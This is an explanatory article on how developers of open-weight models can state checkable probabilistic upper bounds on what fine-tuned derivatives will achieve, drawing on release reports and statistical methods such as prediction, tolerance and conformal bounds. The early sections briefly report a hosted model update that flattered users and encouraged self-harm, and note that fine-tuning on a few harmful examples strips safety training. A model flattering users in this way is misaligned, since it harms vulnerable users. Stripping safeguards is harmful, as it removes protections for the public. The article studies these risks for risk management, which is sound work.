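# Stating conservative bounds on what an open-weight model can do after fine-tuning

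## What a developer claims when it releases model weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers of proprietary models such as Claude or GPT keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that its model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, two Apple desktop computers are enough to run it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, a term he reserves for releases that include the training data and code.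 With only the weights, an outsider can continue the training but cannot repeat it from the start.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text. The result is the base model. They then usually train it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task. A release may contain the base model, the finished version or both.

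Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights, usually with far less data and computing power than pretraining. A fine-tuning recipe is everything that goes into adapting a released model: the data, the training method, the compute, the tools the model may use and the way users prompt it. A fine-tuned derivative is any model made by training the released weights further.

Developers expect people to fine-tune their open-weight models, and they support it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the day Meta published the weights. When Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, customers could immediately fine-tune it on the company's own platform, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Much of this work is harmless or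 beneficial. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes that the winning team in a cyber-defence contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

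### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that a developer cannot ensure that existing copies receive safety updates.

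Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* is the download page for compressed versions of a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026. Earlier files contained a template that could put conflicting instructions into the prompt. Meta made a minor correction to the template and asks on the page that anyone with the old files download them again, but people who miss the notice will keep the old template. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, shows 136,783 downloads in a month.

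If a developer underestimates what a hosted model can do, it can still change the model. After it releases the weights, it can correct only its statement about the model, so that statement has to allow for the fine-tuning others will do.

### What a developer can measure beforehand

Before release, the developer can run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. It can also measure the model's loss on text the model has not seen. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, so lower is better. The developer knows the pretraining compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. It can also run trial fine-tunes for some days, though outsiders will later fine-tune the model for months. Forecasts of later capability start from these measurements. A forecaster typically uses earlier models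 to relate compute or loss to scores after fine-tuning, then predicts the new model's score from that relationship.

None of the measurements covers a model that someone later derives from the release. Meta reports that the published version of Muse Glimmer, at its "high" reasoning setting, scored 76.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to repair, and 51.7 on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. The set-up matters even when the weights are unchanged. Meta warns that if an evaluator leaves too little room for the model's long reasoning, some requests produce no answer and count as wrong, with no error in the logs. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, by training, tools or prompting, and a benchmark score always reflects a particular amount of it.

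Anyone can use the released version, so its score is a lower bound on the best score outsiders can reach. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, and recommends simulated attacks on the weights because these provide "tighter upper bounds". Suppose a trial fine-tune raises a score from 41% to 55% (both figures invented). The 55% is an upper bound in the sense that it may well exceed anything prompting alone would get out of the released version. For further fine-tuning, it is still a lower bound, though a higher one than 41%. A team with better data might reach 60%, and one trial gives no indication of how likely that is, so setting an upper limit also requires a forecast.

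### The five parts of a complete claim

A claim that covers derivatives can take the form

P(*Q* ≤ *u*) ≥ 1 − α, given *A*,

where *Q* is a capability score over the recipes and the period that the claim covers, *u* is the stated bound, α is the accepted chance of exceeding it and *A* is the list of assumptions. Written out, this requires five things of the developer.

A developer that states a bound must name the quantity it limits, such as the percentage of tasks solved on a fixed test, because no one could check an upper limit on "cyber capability". The developer must also say which derivative's score it means, since a typical derivative and the best derivative of the year can score very differently.

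A conservative bound has to name the fine-tuning recipes it covers and their budgets. Casper and colleagues observe that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so defenders can only hope to make the work laborious. The same reasoning applies to capability, because someone with an unlimited budget could overwrite the released weights entirely and train what amounts to a new model. The only safe bound would then be a perfect score. A developer could set its budgets using a rough scale from Tse and colleagues. Ordinary users do not change the weights. Skilled developers have one server and cheap methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, and well-resourced actors have data and compute comparable to the original developer's. The last two groups matter most for the largest models,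 which are expensive to fine-tune. But ordinary users can download a professional team's derivative the day after it is made, so a budget that fits the average user would be too small.

The period matters because the weights stay the same while data, methods and tools improve. If *Q* is the highest score that any derivative has reached so far, it cannot fall over time, so a two-year bound must be at least as high as a one-year bound with the same probability.

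A developer that calls a bound "unlikely" to fail could mean one chance in four or one in a hundred. A numerical probability lets others check the developer's record. If a developer publishes ten bounds and each has exactly a 90% chance of holding, it should expect one of them to fail.

Readers can tell from the assumptions when the claim no longer applies. A forecast may assume, for instance, that recipes will keep improving at their recent rate, or that the benchmark's answers will not leak into anyone's training data. If they do, a high score no longer measures the capability the bound covers.

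A release note might say, "Our tests show that the model poses no significant cyber risk, even if others fine-tune it." The table compares this invented sentence with a complete version, whose numbers are also invented. The test in the complete version consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

| Part | The vague sentence | A complete version (invented) |
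|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Significant cyber risk", with no test or scale | Highest score of any derivative on 200 named capture-the-flag tasks: at most 62% |
| Recipes and budgets | "Fine-tune", with no method or limit | Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, up to 20,000 hours on one specified type of chip, publicly available tools |
| Period | None | 12 months from release |
| Probability | None, though "show" suggests certainty | At least 90% |
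| Assumptions | None | Answers stay out of training data; recipes improve no faster than in the past two years |

If the central forecast for the best derivative was 52% and the stated bound is 62%, the margin, which is the distance between them, is ten points. Suppose a team reaches 65% in the eighth month with 5,000 chip-hours and public tools. The bound has then failed, and although one failure does not refute a 90% claim, it goes on the developer's record. A score of 65% that took 200,000 chip-hours or came in the fifteenth month would fall outside the claim's conditions. No result could test the vague sentence until someone had decided what "significant" means.

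### What the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework asks for

The framework by Tse and colleagues comes jointly from Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It applies to open-weight models whose capabilities in risk-relevant domains approach or match those of frontier models. Its predecessor, a more general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, often relies on a developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. The new framework replaces the steps that depend on this control.

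Tse and colleagues write that before releasing weights, developers "must reason about a distribution of possible downstream model variants" instead of a single deployed system. A distribution is the right object for a statistical claim because a developer could bound its average, spread or quantiles. Elsewhere, they want risk assessment to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, which they equate with the worst case. A developer could describe the distribution by reporting the score below which 95% of derivatives will fall, but that score could be far below the distribution's maximum. Tse and colleagues do not say whether a developer should publish a description of the distribution or its worst case.

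The framework also recommends that an open-weight model, measured as released, should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model. This is because outsiders can extract more capability from the weights than the released version displays, and because the developer has less control over who uses that capability and where. Suppose, using invented figures, that the threshold is 60 for a hosted model and 50 for an open one. The ten-point reduction has to cover both reasons. A developer that adds an allowance for fine-tuning to its forecast, and then compares the result with the lowered threshold, counts the fine-tuning gain twice. It could avoid this if it knew how much of the reduction was for each reason, but the framework doesn't specify the size of the reduction or how it divides between the two.

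Residual risk is the risk that remains after all precautions, and for released weights the main precaution left is the model's safety training. A small number of harmful examples can undo that training, and some tests make safeguards look more durable than they are. Estimates of residual risk are therefore more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Tse and colleagues want developers to reflect this in how they report and use the estimates, but their framework is less specific about how to do so than about the cause of the uncertainty. The added uncertainty comes from doubt about whether safeguards will survive, and a developer could remove most of that doubt by assuming they will not and testing a version of the model without them. The developer would still not know how much new skill further training can add, which is the larger problem for a bound on capability.

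The framework gives no quantile, interval or confidence level for the wider uncertainty, and no size for the safety margin. An evaluation places a model in one of three zones. Green permits full release, yellow calls for restricted or staged release, and red suspends release. To count as green, a model must carry broadly acceptable risk both as a base model and after modification by others. The framework favors a holistic judgment over separate tests, and it acknowledges that different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model. That may be reasonable for a first document of its kind, since the framework says nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open weights. But two developers could both follow it, attach very different margins to the same forecast, and have no way to settle which margin was too small.

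### What two releases of 2026 report

Besides internal evaluations and tests by four outside organisations, Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It reports that the variants gave no new uplift and "remained comparable to existing open-weight models".

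This is evidence about derivatives, but it covers a narrow range of fine-tuning methods. Training a model to comply removes its refusals but need not teach it anything about the task. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a more demanding trial, in which the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Thinking Machines concluded that release was "not likely" to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, but it does not give its trial's budget or say how long the conclusion should hold. This relative standard fits the view, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a high-level consensus, that openness should be judged by the risk it adds to existing alternatives. A relative claim can still become false if someone improves Inkling by more than others improve the models in the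 comparison. Thinking Machines acknowledges some of these limits, calling testing an imperfect proxy for real-world capability and listing how uncertainty should affect release decisions among its open questions.

On Muse Glimmer's model page, Meta rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" based on benchmarks and further tests. It infers the same rating for cyber and loss-of-control risk because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. But a model that is weaker at release may not remain weaker after outsiders train it further. Meta offers the full-precision weights for fine-tuning, but the page includes no results for a fine-tuned version and refers readers to a separate safety report on Muse Spark for Meta's methods.

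Meta judges Muse Glimmer unlikely to enable new threats "upon release", partly because it scores below larger open-weight models on chemistry and biology. Meta also publishes the scores of one of those models, Kimi K3. The gap between the two models ranges from 1.7 to 17.4 points across the six benchmarks. It is smallest on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, where Muse Glimmer scored 80.2% and Kimi K3 81.9%. Fine-tuning that added two points there would put Muse Glimmer ahead of Kimi K3's published score.

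## Point forecasts, confidence intervals, prediction bounds and tolerance bounds

A developer that wants to bound the scores of future derivatives can start from how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose that for each of ten earlier open-weight releases, someone forecast the highest score any derivative would reach on a fixed test within a year, and later recorded the actual score. The error is the actual score minus the forecast, so a positive error means that derivatives did better than expected. In order of size, the ten errors in percentage points (invented, like every score and forecast in this example) are

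−5, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 8.

A real forecaster would have to collect them from the record of past releases. Their mean ē is 1 and their standard deviation is

*s* = √( Σ(*eᵢ* − ē)² / (*n* − 1) ) = √(144/9) = 4.

The same forecasting method gives 51% for a new release. The method has been one percentage point too low on average, so the forecaster raises the central forecast to 52%.

A point forecast is a single number, such as 52%, with no indication of how far off it may be. If errors fall above and below their mean equally often, half of releases will exceed their central forecasts, so a developer cannot use the central forecast as a bound. The developer must add a margin, whose size depends on what the bound is supposed to cover.

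### Three upper limits from the same ten errors

For now, we assume that the errors are independent draws from one normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each limit below is the central forecast plus a multiple of *s*.

An upper confidence limit for the mean is a number *U*, calculated from the past errors, for which

P(μ ≤ *U*) = 0.95.

The mean μ is fixed, and the probability refers to the sample. If many forecasters each drew ten errors and calculated *U* in the same way, 95% of them would get a number above μ. The formula is *U* = ē + *t*·*s*/√*n*, where *t* is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution. This distribution replaces the normal one when *s* is estimated from few data. For ten errors (nine degrees of freedom), *t* is 1.833, so the margin is 1.833*s*/√10, or 0.58*s*. This is 2.3 points, which puts the limit at 54.3%.

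This limit accounts only for the uncertainty in estimating the average error from ten errors. With enough past releases, the margin would shrink toward zero, but the errors for individual releases would vary as much as before. Three of the ten errors exceed the mean by more than 2.3 points, and under the normal assumption about 30% of new releases would too. A developer that published 54.3% as a 95% bound on its own model would be wrong about six times as often as it claimed.

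A fitted curve often comes with a confidence band for the mean, which is easy to mistake for a prediction bound on a new run. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, fit a power law to the losses of synthetic training runs and extrapolate it to a larger run. Their 90% band is for the mean of the logarithm of the loss above its floor, and it assumes that the floor and the power law are right. It leaves out the scatter of a single new run around the curve.

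A prediction bound includes that scatter. It is a number *U* for which

P(*e*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *U*) = 0.95,

where *e*ₙ₊₁ is the error of the next release, and the probability covers both the draw of the past errors and the draw of the new one. The new error differs from ē for two reasons. It has its own variance σ², and ē misses μ with variance σ²/*n*. The two add up to σ²(1 + 1/*n*), so the bound is

*U* = ē + *t*·*s*·√(1 + 1/*n*).

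For ten errors the margin is 1.833 × 1.049*s*, or 1.92*s*. That is 7.7 points, and the bound is 59.7%.

ASTM Standardization News (2011) compares confidence and prediction intervals using 22 adhesion tests of an alloy, with a mean of 13.71 and a standard deviation of 3.55. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 12.14 to 15.28. The prediction formula gives an interval of about 6.2 to 21.3 for the next specimen, which is nearly five times as wide.

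A tolerance bound is a limit on a share of all cases. Young (2016), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, defines it with one probability inside another:

P( P(*e* ≤ *U* | past errors) ≥ 0.95 ) = 0.95.

The inner probability is the share of all future errors that lie below *U*, once *U* has been calculated from the past errors. The outer probability is the confidence that this share is at least 95%. A "95%/95%" bound gives both numbers, which need not be equal. Young gives the example of a machine that fills one-litre milk containers. From 20 containers with a mean of 1.004 litres, he calculates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all containers hold less than 1.046 litres.

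To find the multiple *k*, note that 95% of a normal distribution lies below μ + 1.645σ. The bound ē + *k*·*s* has to reach that point in 95% of samples. Rearranged, the condition is that

( 1.645√*n* − √*n*(ē − μ)/σ ) / (*s*/σ) ≤ *k*√*n*

with probability 0.95. The numerator is a normal variable with mean 1.645√*n* and variance 1, and the denominator is the estimated standard deviation relative to the true one. Their ratio has what statisticians call a noncentral t distribution, so

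*k* = *t*ₙ₋₁;₀.₉₅(1.645√*n*) / √*n*,

where the number in brackets is the amount by which the distribution is shifted. Young's software gives *k* = 2.911 for ten cases. The margin is 11.6 points and the bound 63.6%.

| | What it limits | Margin at 95%, ten errors | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | Nothing | 0 | 52% |
| Confidence limit | The average error | 0.58*s* | 54.3% |
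| Prediction bound | The error of the next release | 1.92*s* | 59.7% |
| Tolerance bound (95%/95%) | At least 95% of all errors | 2.91*s* | 63.6% |

With twenty errors, the confidence, prediction and tolerance margins would fall to 0.39*s*, 1.77*s* and 2.40*s*. With unlimited data, the confidence margin would fall to zero and the other two would both fall to 1.645*s*. The prediction and tolerance margins therefore differ only because there are few past cases, and with ten cases the difference is large.

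The term "95% tolerance bound" in a release note can be ambiguous. Proschan, comparing intervals expressed as multiples of *s*, lists two kinds of tolerance interval. One contains a given share of the population on average over repeated samples, and the other contains at least that share in a stated proportion of samples. The average version has the same margin as a prediction bound for one new case, so a developer could use the name "tolerance" for either 1.92*s* or 2.91*s*.

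A prediction bound suits a claim about a single release, P(*Q* ≤ *u*) ≥ 1 − α. A tolerance bound is better for a standing rule. For example, an industry body might apply one margin to every release for years and want assurance that no more than one release in twenty will exceed its bound. If the ten past errors happened to be unusually small, a prediction margin calculated from them would be too small for all those releases. The tolerance margin guards against such a sample, and in the example it also works as a prediction bound of about 99%.

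A developer planning several releases may instead want the bounds for all of them to hold. ASTM Standardization News describes a simple correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of future cases. For five releases, each bound may fail 1% of the time, so *t* rises from 1.833 to 2.821 and the margin becomes 2.96*s*. This is slightly more than the tolerance margin, but it covers only those five releases.

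### When the forecast comes from a fitted line

Most forecasts of this kind use a line or curve that relates scores to pretraining compute, and then the margin also depends on where the new model lies. For a straight line through *n* past models, with *x* the logarithm of compute, the margins are

- *t*·*s*·√( 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)²/*S* ) for the height of the line, and
- *t*·*s*·√( 1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)²/*S* ) for one new model,

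where x̄ is the average *x* of the past models, *S* is the sum of (*xᵢ* − x̄)² and *s* now measures the scatter around the line. A line has a slope as well as a height to estimate, which leaves eight degrees of freedom from ten models and raises *t* to 1.860.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the ten models are evenly spaced in *x*. At the middle of their range, the margins are 0.59*s* for the line and 1.95*s* for a new model. Three steps beyond the largest model, they are 1.64*s* and 2.48*s*, because an error in the slope matters more the further the forecaster extends the line. Neither formula allows for a bend in the true relationship after the last data point. Zhao and Ren point out that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve.

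### Why the claim needs only an upper limit

If the best derivative of a new release scores 40% instead of the expected 52%, the forecast was poor but the developer's safety claim still holds. Only a score above the bound can make that claim false, so the developer can put the whole permitted 5% chance of error above the bound.

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is a 97.5% upper bound. For ten errors, that upper end lies 2.37*s* above the central forecast, compared with 1.92*s* for the one-sided 95% bound. A developer that quotes the upper end as its "95% bound" has set a wider margin than it needed. Similarly, the top of a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is a 90% upper bound, though people usually call the range an 80% interval.

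### Limits that do not assume a normal distribution

The normal formulas depend on the shape of the upper tail, and ten errors contain very little information about it. The real shape is also likely to be lopsided if the quantity is the best score of many derivatives, because one unusually successful fine-tune can raise that score a long way, while an unusually bad one leaves it unchanged. Large positive errors would then be more common than a normal curve implies, and the margins above would be too small.

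A forecaster can avoid the question of shape by counting. Assume only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the past and new cases could be swapped in order without changing their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among all *n* + 1 errors. It exceeds every past error with probability 1/(*n* + 1), barring ties, so the largest past error is a prediction bound with probability

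*n*/(*n* + 1).

In the example, the largest of the ten errors is 8 percentage points. Adding it to the unadjusted forecast of 51% gives a bound of 59%, which holds with probability 10/11, or about 91%. A 95% bound requires 19 past cases, since 19/20 is 0.95.

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941 how to get tolerance bounds by counting. Let *q* be the value below which 95% of all errors lie. One error falls below *q* with probability 0.95, and if the errors are independent, all *n* do so with probability 0.95ⁿ. Only then does the largest error fail to reach *q*. The confidence that the largest error lies above at least 95% of all errors is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and a 95%/95% bound requires

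1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

If errors are independent draws from the same distribution, the largest of n errors is an upper bound on at least 95% of that distribution with confidence 1 − 0.95^n. This confidence is 0.949 with 58 cases and 0.952 with 59, so 95% confidence requires at least 59 cases. For 99% confidence, the minimum is 90. With only ten cases, the confidence is 40%.

The largest error among 19 cases can equal the largest among 59, but the two bounds carry different guarantees. With 19 cases, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that fewer than 95% of future errors will fall below the largest one, and a 14% chance that fewer than 90% will. In other samples, the largest error exceeds nearly all future errors, which brings the average coverage to exactly 95%.

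The 59-case rule is common in nuclear safety, where analysts run a computer simulation of an accident 59 times with varied inputs and take the worst result. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. The method tends to overestimate the 95th percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a standard normal distribution and got an estimate of 2.313 from 59 runs, about 41% above the true value of 1.645. If the analyst knew that the distribution was normal, the tolerance formula would need a margin of only about 2.0 standard deviations for the same 59 runs.

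A forecaster cannot generate more past releases the way an analyst can run more simulations, and 59 releases may not be 59 independent cases. Forecasts for models in the same family often err in the same direction, which also undermines exchangeability unless the forecaster uses conformal methods designed for grouped data.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction extends the ranking argument to any forecasting method and to probabilities other than *n*/(*n* + 1). In the split version, the forecaster keeps some past releases out of the fitting and uses them only to measure errors.

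1. Divide the releases at random into a fitting set and a calibration set, here ten each.
2. Fit the forecasting method to the fitting set alone.
3. Use it to forecast the calibration releases, and subtract each forecast from the actual score.
4. Choose the permitted chance of failure α and calculate *r* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the size of the calibration set.
5. Take the *r*th smallest error and add it to the forecast for the new release.

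The ten errors of the example could have come from such a calibration set:

| Release | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) | Error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 37 | +3 | 7 |
| B | 41 | 39 | −2 | 3 |
| C | 29 | 34 | +5 | 9 |
| D | 46 | 46 | 0 | 5 |
| E | 38 | 33 | −5 | 1 |
| F | 52 | 60 | +8 | 10 |
| G | 44 | 43 | −1 | 4 |
| H | 49 | 53 | +4 | 8 |
| I | 57 | 54 | −3 | 2 |
| J | 47 | 48 | +1 | 6 |

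For an 80% bound, *r* is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth smallest error is 5, so the bound on the new release is 51 + 5 = 56%. For a 90% bound, *r* is 9.9, rounded up to 10. The tenth smallest error is 8, so the bound is 51 + 8 = 59%. For a 95% bound, *r* is 10.45, rounded up to 11, but there are only ten errors, so the only bound this method can justify is the maximum score of 100%. The normal formula gave a 95% bound from the same ten errors only by assuming the shape of the tail beyond the largest error.

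The ranking argument requires the split in step 1. Fitting a line makes the errors on the fitted data small, so those errors are usually smaller than the error on a new release. The fit uses neither the calibration releases nor the new one, so if these releases are exchangeable, their errors are too.

The coverage guarantee is an average over releases. A forecaster could have 99% coverage for small models and 70% for large ones, and still reach 90% overall if about two thirds of the releases were small. That would be a problem if the large models carried most of the risk.

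### Coverage and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall under the bounds set for them. If a developer publishes twenty 95% bounds and outsiders exceed one of them, its coverage is 95%. Sharpness is how close the bounds are to the forecasts. A developer can always achieve perfect coverage by stating that no derivative will score above 100%, but that bound is useless because it holds for any model. Conformal prediction maintains coverage even if the forecasting method is bad, but it does so by widening the margins, so a bad method results in poor sharpness.

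Forecasters can score both at once with the pinball loss. For a bound *u* meant to hold with probability τ and an actual score *y*, the loss is

- τ(*y* − *u*) if *y* is above or equal to the bound, and
- (1 − τ)(*u* − *y*) if *y* is below it.

At τ = 0.95, each point by which the derivative exceeds the bound adds 19 times as much to the loss as a point of unused margin. In an invented example, nineteen releases score 53% and one scores 65%. Setting every bound at 60% gives a total loss of 11.4. Setting them all at 100% gives 46.4, all from unused margin, and setting them at 50% gives 68.4, because every release exceeds its bound. Over many cases, a forecaster minimises the loss by placing the bound where a share τ of outcomes falls below it. Training a model to minimise this loss is called quantile regression.

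In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network in this way to forecast benchmark accuracy. The network takes a language model's accuracy over the first 20% of a pretraining run and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 pieces of held-out text, and predicts accuracy at later points in the same run as five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They trained the network on 144 public pretraining runs, each scored on 66 tasks, and tested it on runs with new random seeds, a new pretraining dataset, and other model families and architectures.

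The network's median forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. A conventional method that fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain 80% of outcomes, contained 77.6%. It contained 74.6% when they removed the text probabilities from the input.

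These intervals are slightly too narrow, but their 77.6% coverage is encouragingly close to the intended 80%. Coverage alone gives limited information about the upper bound because it does not separate outcomes above the interval from those below it. If the 22.4% of misses divided evenly, about 11% of outcomes exceeded the upper end, against an intended 10%. If most misses were on the high side, the upper end failed far more often. There were also only 18 test runs. Each run includes many checkpoints and tasks, but these are not independent tests, since errors within a run are likely to be related.

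One overall error figure can also hide large differences between tasks. The network's average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and 5.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. A developer that used one margin for both would make it far too wide for HellaSwag or far too narrow for BoolQ. The S-shaped curves had errors about four times as large on new families and architectures as on runs that differed only in their random seed, so a margin based on the seed errors alone would have been much too small for the new families and architectures.

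Hu and colleagues predicted how a model would score on classification tasks later in the same developer's pretraining run, not what outsiders would achieve by fine-tuning the finished weights with their own data and methods. They suggest adding conformal prediction to their method to obtain a coverage guarantee. For a release bound, the method would have to be calibrated on past releases whose later derivatives someone had found and scored, because prediction errors from unfinished pretraining runs are not exchangeable with prediction errors for those derivatives.

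## Average, high quantile or maximum: which fine-tuned derivative the bound covers

In the example with ten past releases, the forecaster predicted the highest score that any derivative would reach. Predicting the score of a typical derivative, or a score that only a few derivatives would exceed, would have given a different bound for the same weights.

Suppose that each fine-tuning attempt within the recipes and period of the claim produces a derivative with score *Y*, and let *F*(*y*) be the probability that *Y* is at most *y*. The typical derivative has the median score, at which *F* equals 0.5. A high quantile is a score at which *F* is close to 1. Only 2% of derivatives exceed the 0.98 quantile, for instance. The best derivative is the highest scorer of *N* attempts. If the attempts are independent, all of them stay at or below *y* with probability

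P(best of *N* ≤ *y*) = *F*(*y*)ᴺ.

The median and other quantiles don't depend on the number of attempts, *N*, but the best score tends to rise with it. In an invented example, scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 45% and a standard deviation of 4 points. The median derivative scores 45%, and the 0.98 quantile is 53.2%. The best of 1,000 attempts has an even chance of exceeding 57.8%.

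Which derivative the bound should cover depends on how harm would occur. If thousands of people each fine-tune a model to write scam messages, the typical derivative largely determines the damage. A group that needs one model capable of breaking into a bank will look for the best one available. For that kind of harm, the developer has to estimate *N*, the number of attempts, which it can do from a budget. If a team has 20,000 chip-hours and an attempt takes 500, the team can make 40 attempts, and 50 such teams can make 2,000 (all figures invented). All the teams' attempts count because any team may publish its result.

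### Estimating a high quantile from thousands of models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask what score a developer with a given pretraining budget can expect to reach after post-training (all training that follows pretraining). They use about 2,000 evaluations of their own and about 5,000 existing ones, largely from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025. For each model, they record its score *y*, from 0 to 1, and the estimated pretraining compute *C* of its base model, so all derivatives of one base model have the same *C*.

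Their capability boundary is the 0.98 quantile of *y* for a given *z* = log₁₀ *C*. They model it as an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *βz*)).

Here *y*₀ is the lowest level of the curve, *L* is its total rise, and *a* and *β* set where and how steeply it rises. The constraint *β* ≥ 0 keeps the curve from falling as compute grows, and *y*₀ + *L* cannot exceed 1.

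They fit the curve with a smoothed version of the pinball loss. With *u* = *y* − *q*(*z*), each model contributes

(1/κ) log(1 + e^(κ*u*)) + (τ − 1)*u*,

where τ is 0.98 and κ, which controls the smoothing, is 50. A small penalty on the parameters keeps the calculation stable. Well above the curve, an extra point of distance adds 49 times as much loss as it does well below the curve (0.98 against 0.02), so the curve settles near the top of the scores. The smoothing tends to push it slightly higher still. If every model at some level of compute scored exactly 50%, the true 0.98 quantile would be 50%, but this loss, without the penalty, would be smallest at 57.8%. The effect is smaller where scores are widely spread, and it makes the boundary more cautious.

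For a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, Zhang and colleagues estimate these boundaries:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Lvl 5 | The hardest of a set of competition problems | 53.9% |
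| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% |

The gap between a base model and the boundary varies greatly by task. On MMLU-Pro, the base models already score close to the boundary for their compute, while on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval they score far below it. A developer that has measured only its base model therefore knows much less about how high derivatives could score on MATH Lvl 5 than on MMLU-Pro.

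### How well the boundary held for later models

To test the method over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, and each of the three quarters to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it, which gave three tests for each benchmark.

They also compared the sigmoid with three alternatives. The average coverage error in the next period was 3.6 percentage points for a single constant that ignores compute, 2.8 for a separate constant in each band of compute, 2.4 for a more flexible rising curve and 2.2 for the sigmoid. Taking compute into account clearly reduces the error, though the single constant was only 1.4 points worse than the sigmoid.

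On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, coverage stayed within two points of the intended 98%. That is a good result for planning a training budget but less reassuring for a safety claim, because only 2% of models are meant to exceed the boundary. If coverage is 96%, twice as many models exceed it as the developer expected.

Newer models exceeded the boundary too often on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. On the benchmarks with notable errors, the largest deviations were in a few bands of medium to high compute. So a boundary that was right for small models could have been too low for the models a safety claim is most likely to concern.

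To avoid extrapolation, Zhang and colleagues also excluded from their tests any later model whose compute fell outside the range of the earlier period. This makes the comparison between curves fairer, but a developer releasing its largest model yet may have to extrapolate, and the tests don't show how large the resulting error would be. The tests also cover predictions only one quarter ahead, while a release bound might have to hold for a year or more.

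The boundary pools models with the same compute, whatever their base model. Suppose two base models used equal compute and have the same number of derivatives, but one has much better derivatives. If 4% of that model's derivatives exceed the pooled boundary and none of the other's do, the boundary still has 98% coverage overall. A developer that applies the pooled boundary to its own release assumes that the release's derivatives will resemble the average for that compute.

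### New models from old and new families

The leaderboard omitted many models, and developers released many more after it closed. Zhang and colleagues therefore evaluated more open-weight models from April 2024 to March 2026, a collection they call PROTEUS-2K. They report 2,400 models, although their breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346. Most are the compatible models with the most likes on Hugging Face, and they added recent releases from well-known laboratories by hand. For models released after the leaderboard closed, they separated derivatives of base models already on the leaderboard from derivatives of new base models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

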